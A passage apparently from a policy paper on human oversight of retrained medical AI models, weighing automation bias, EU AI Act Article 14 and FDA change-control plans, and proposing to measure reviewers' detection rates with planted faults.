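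Suppose a retrained model misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its answer. The hospital and the manufacturer can say that she had the authority to overrule it. But if she had two minutes for the scan and nobody had tested whether she could recognise that kind of error, her authority did more to protect them from blame than to keep the patient safe.

The experiments on automation bias described earlier support the first part of Green's argument. They also cast doubt on Article 14's awareness requirement, since training and instructions have not reliably prevented the bias. The evidence for the second part is less direct, because those experiments measured people's errors and not who took the blame.

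A defender of these rules can reply that oversight can be more than nominal if the rules define what counts as a mistake and require records. In the intensive-care example, the plan sets in advance how much sensitivity the model may lose, so an inspector can repeat the calculation and check whether the manufacturer should have released the model. If the limit was too generous, the manufacturer that proposed it and the FDA that accepted it are responsible, rather than the employee who approved the release.

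This is a good reply where a numerical test determines the result. The FDA also treats human judgment as something to measure, asking how a manufacturer accounts for errors by the clinicians who supply the reference answers and whether those errors tend to occur on the same cases as the device's errors.

The reply is weaker for Article 14, which does not require anyone to measure how often an overseer catches a wrong output. Approval records alone don't establish that rate. If a reviewer has approved all 200 models she was given, they may all have been good, or she may have stopped checking. An inspector could estimate the rate by planting 20 faulty models or cases among her work. If she caught 18, her true detection rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than the record of 200 approvals.

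Green would require the evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show that the proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to review the decision. For a retraining loop, the manufacturer could test its reviewers on planted faults before the first round and repeat the test when the model or their workload changes. If the reviewers failed, the plan could not count their approval as a safeguard, and the manufacturer would need a better automatic test, more time for each review, or a narrower use for the device.
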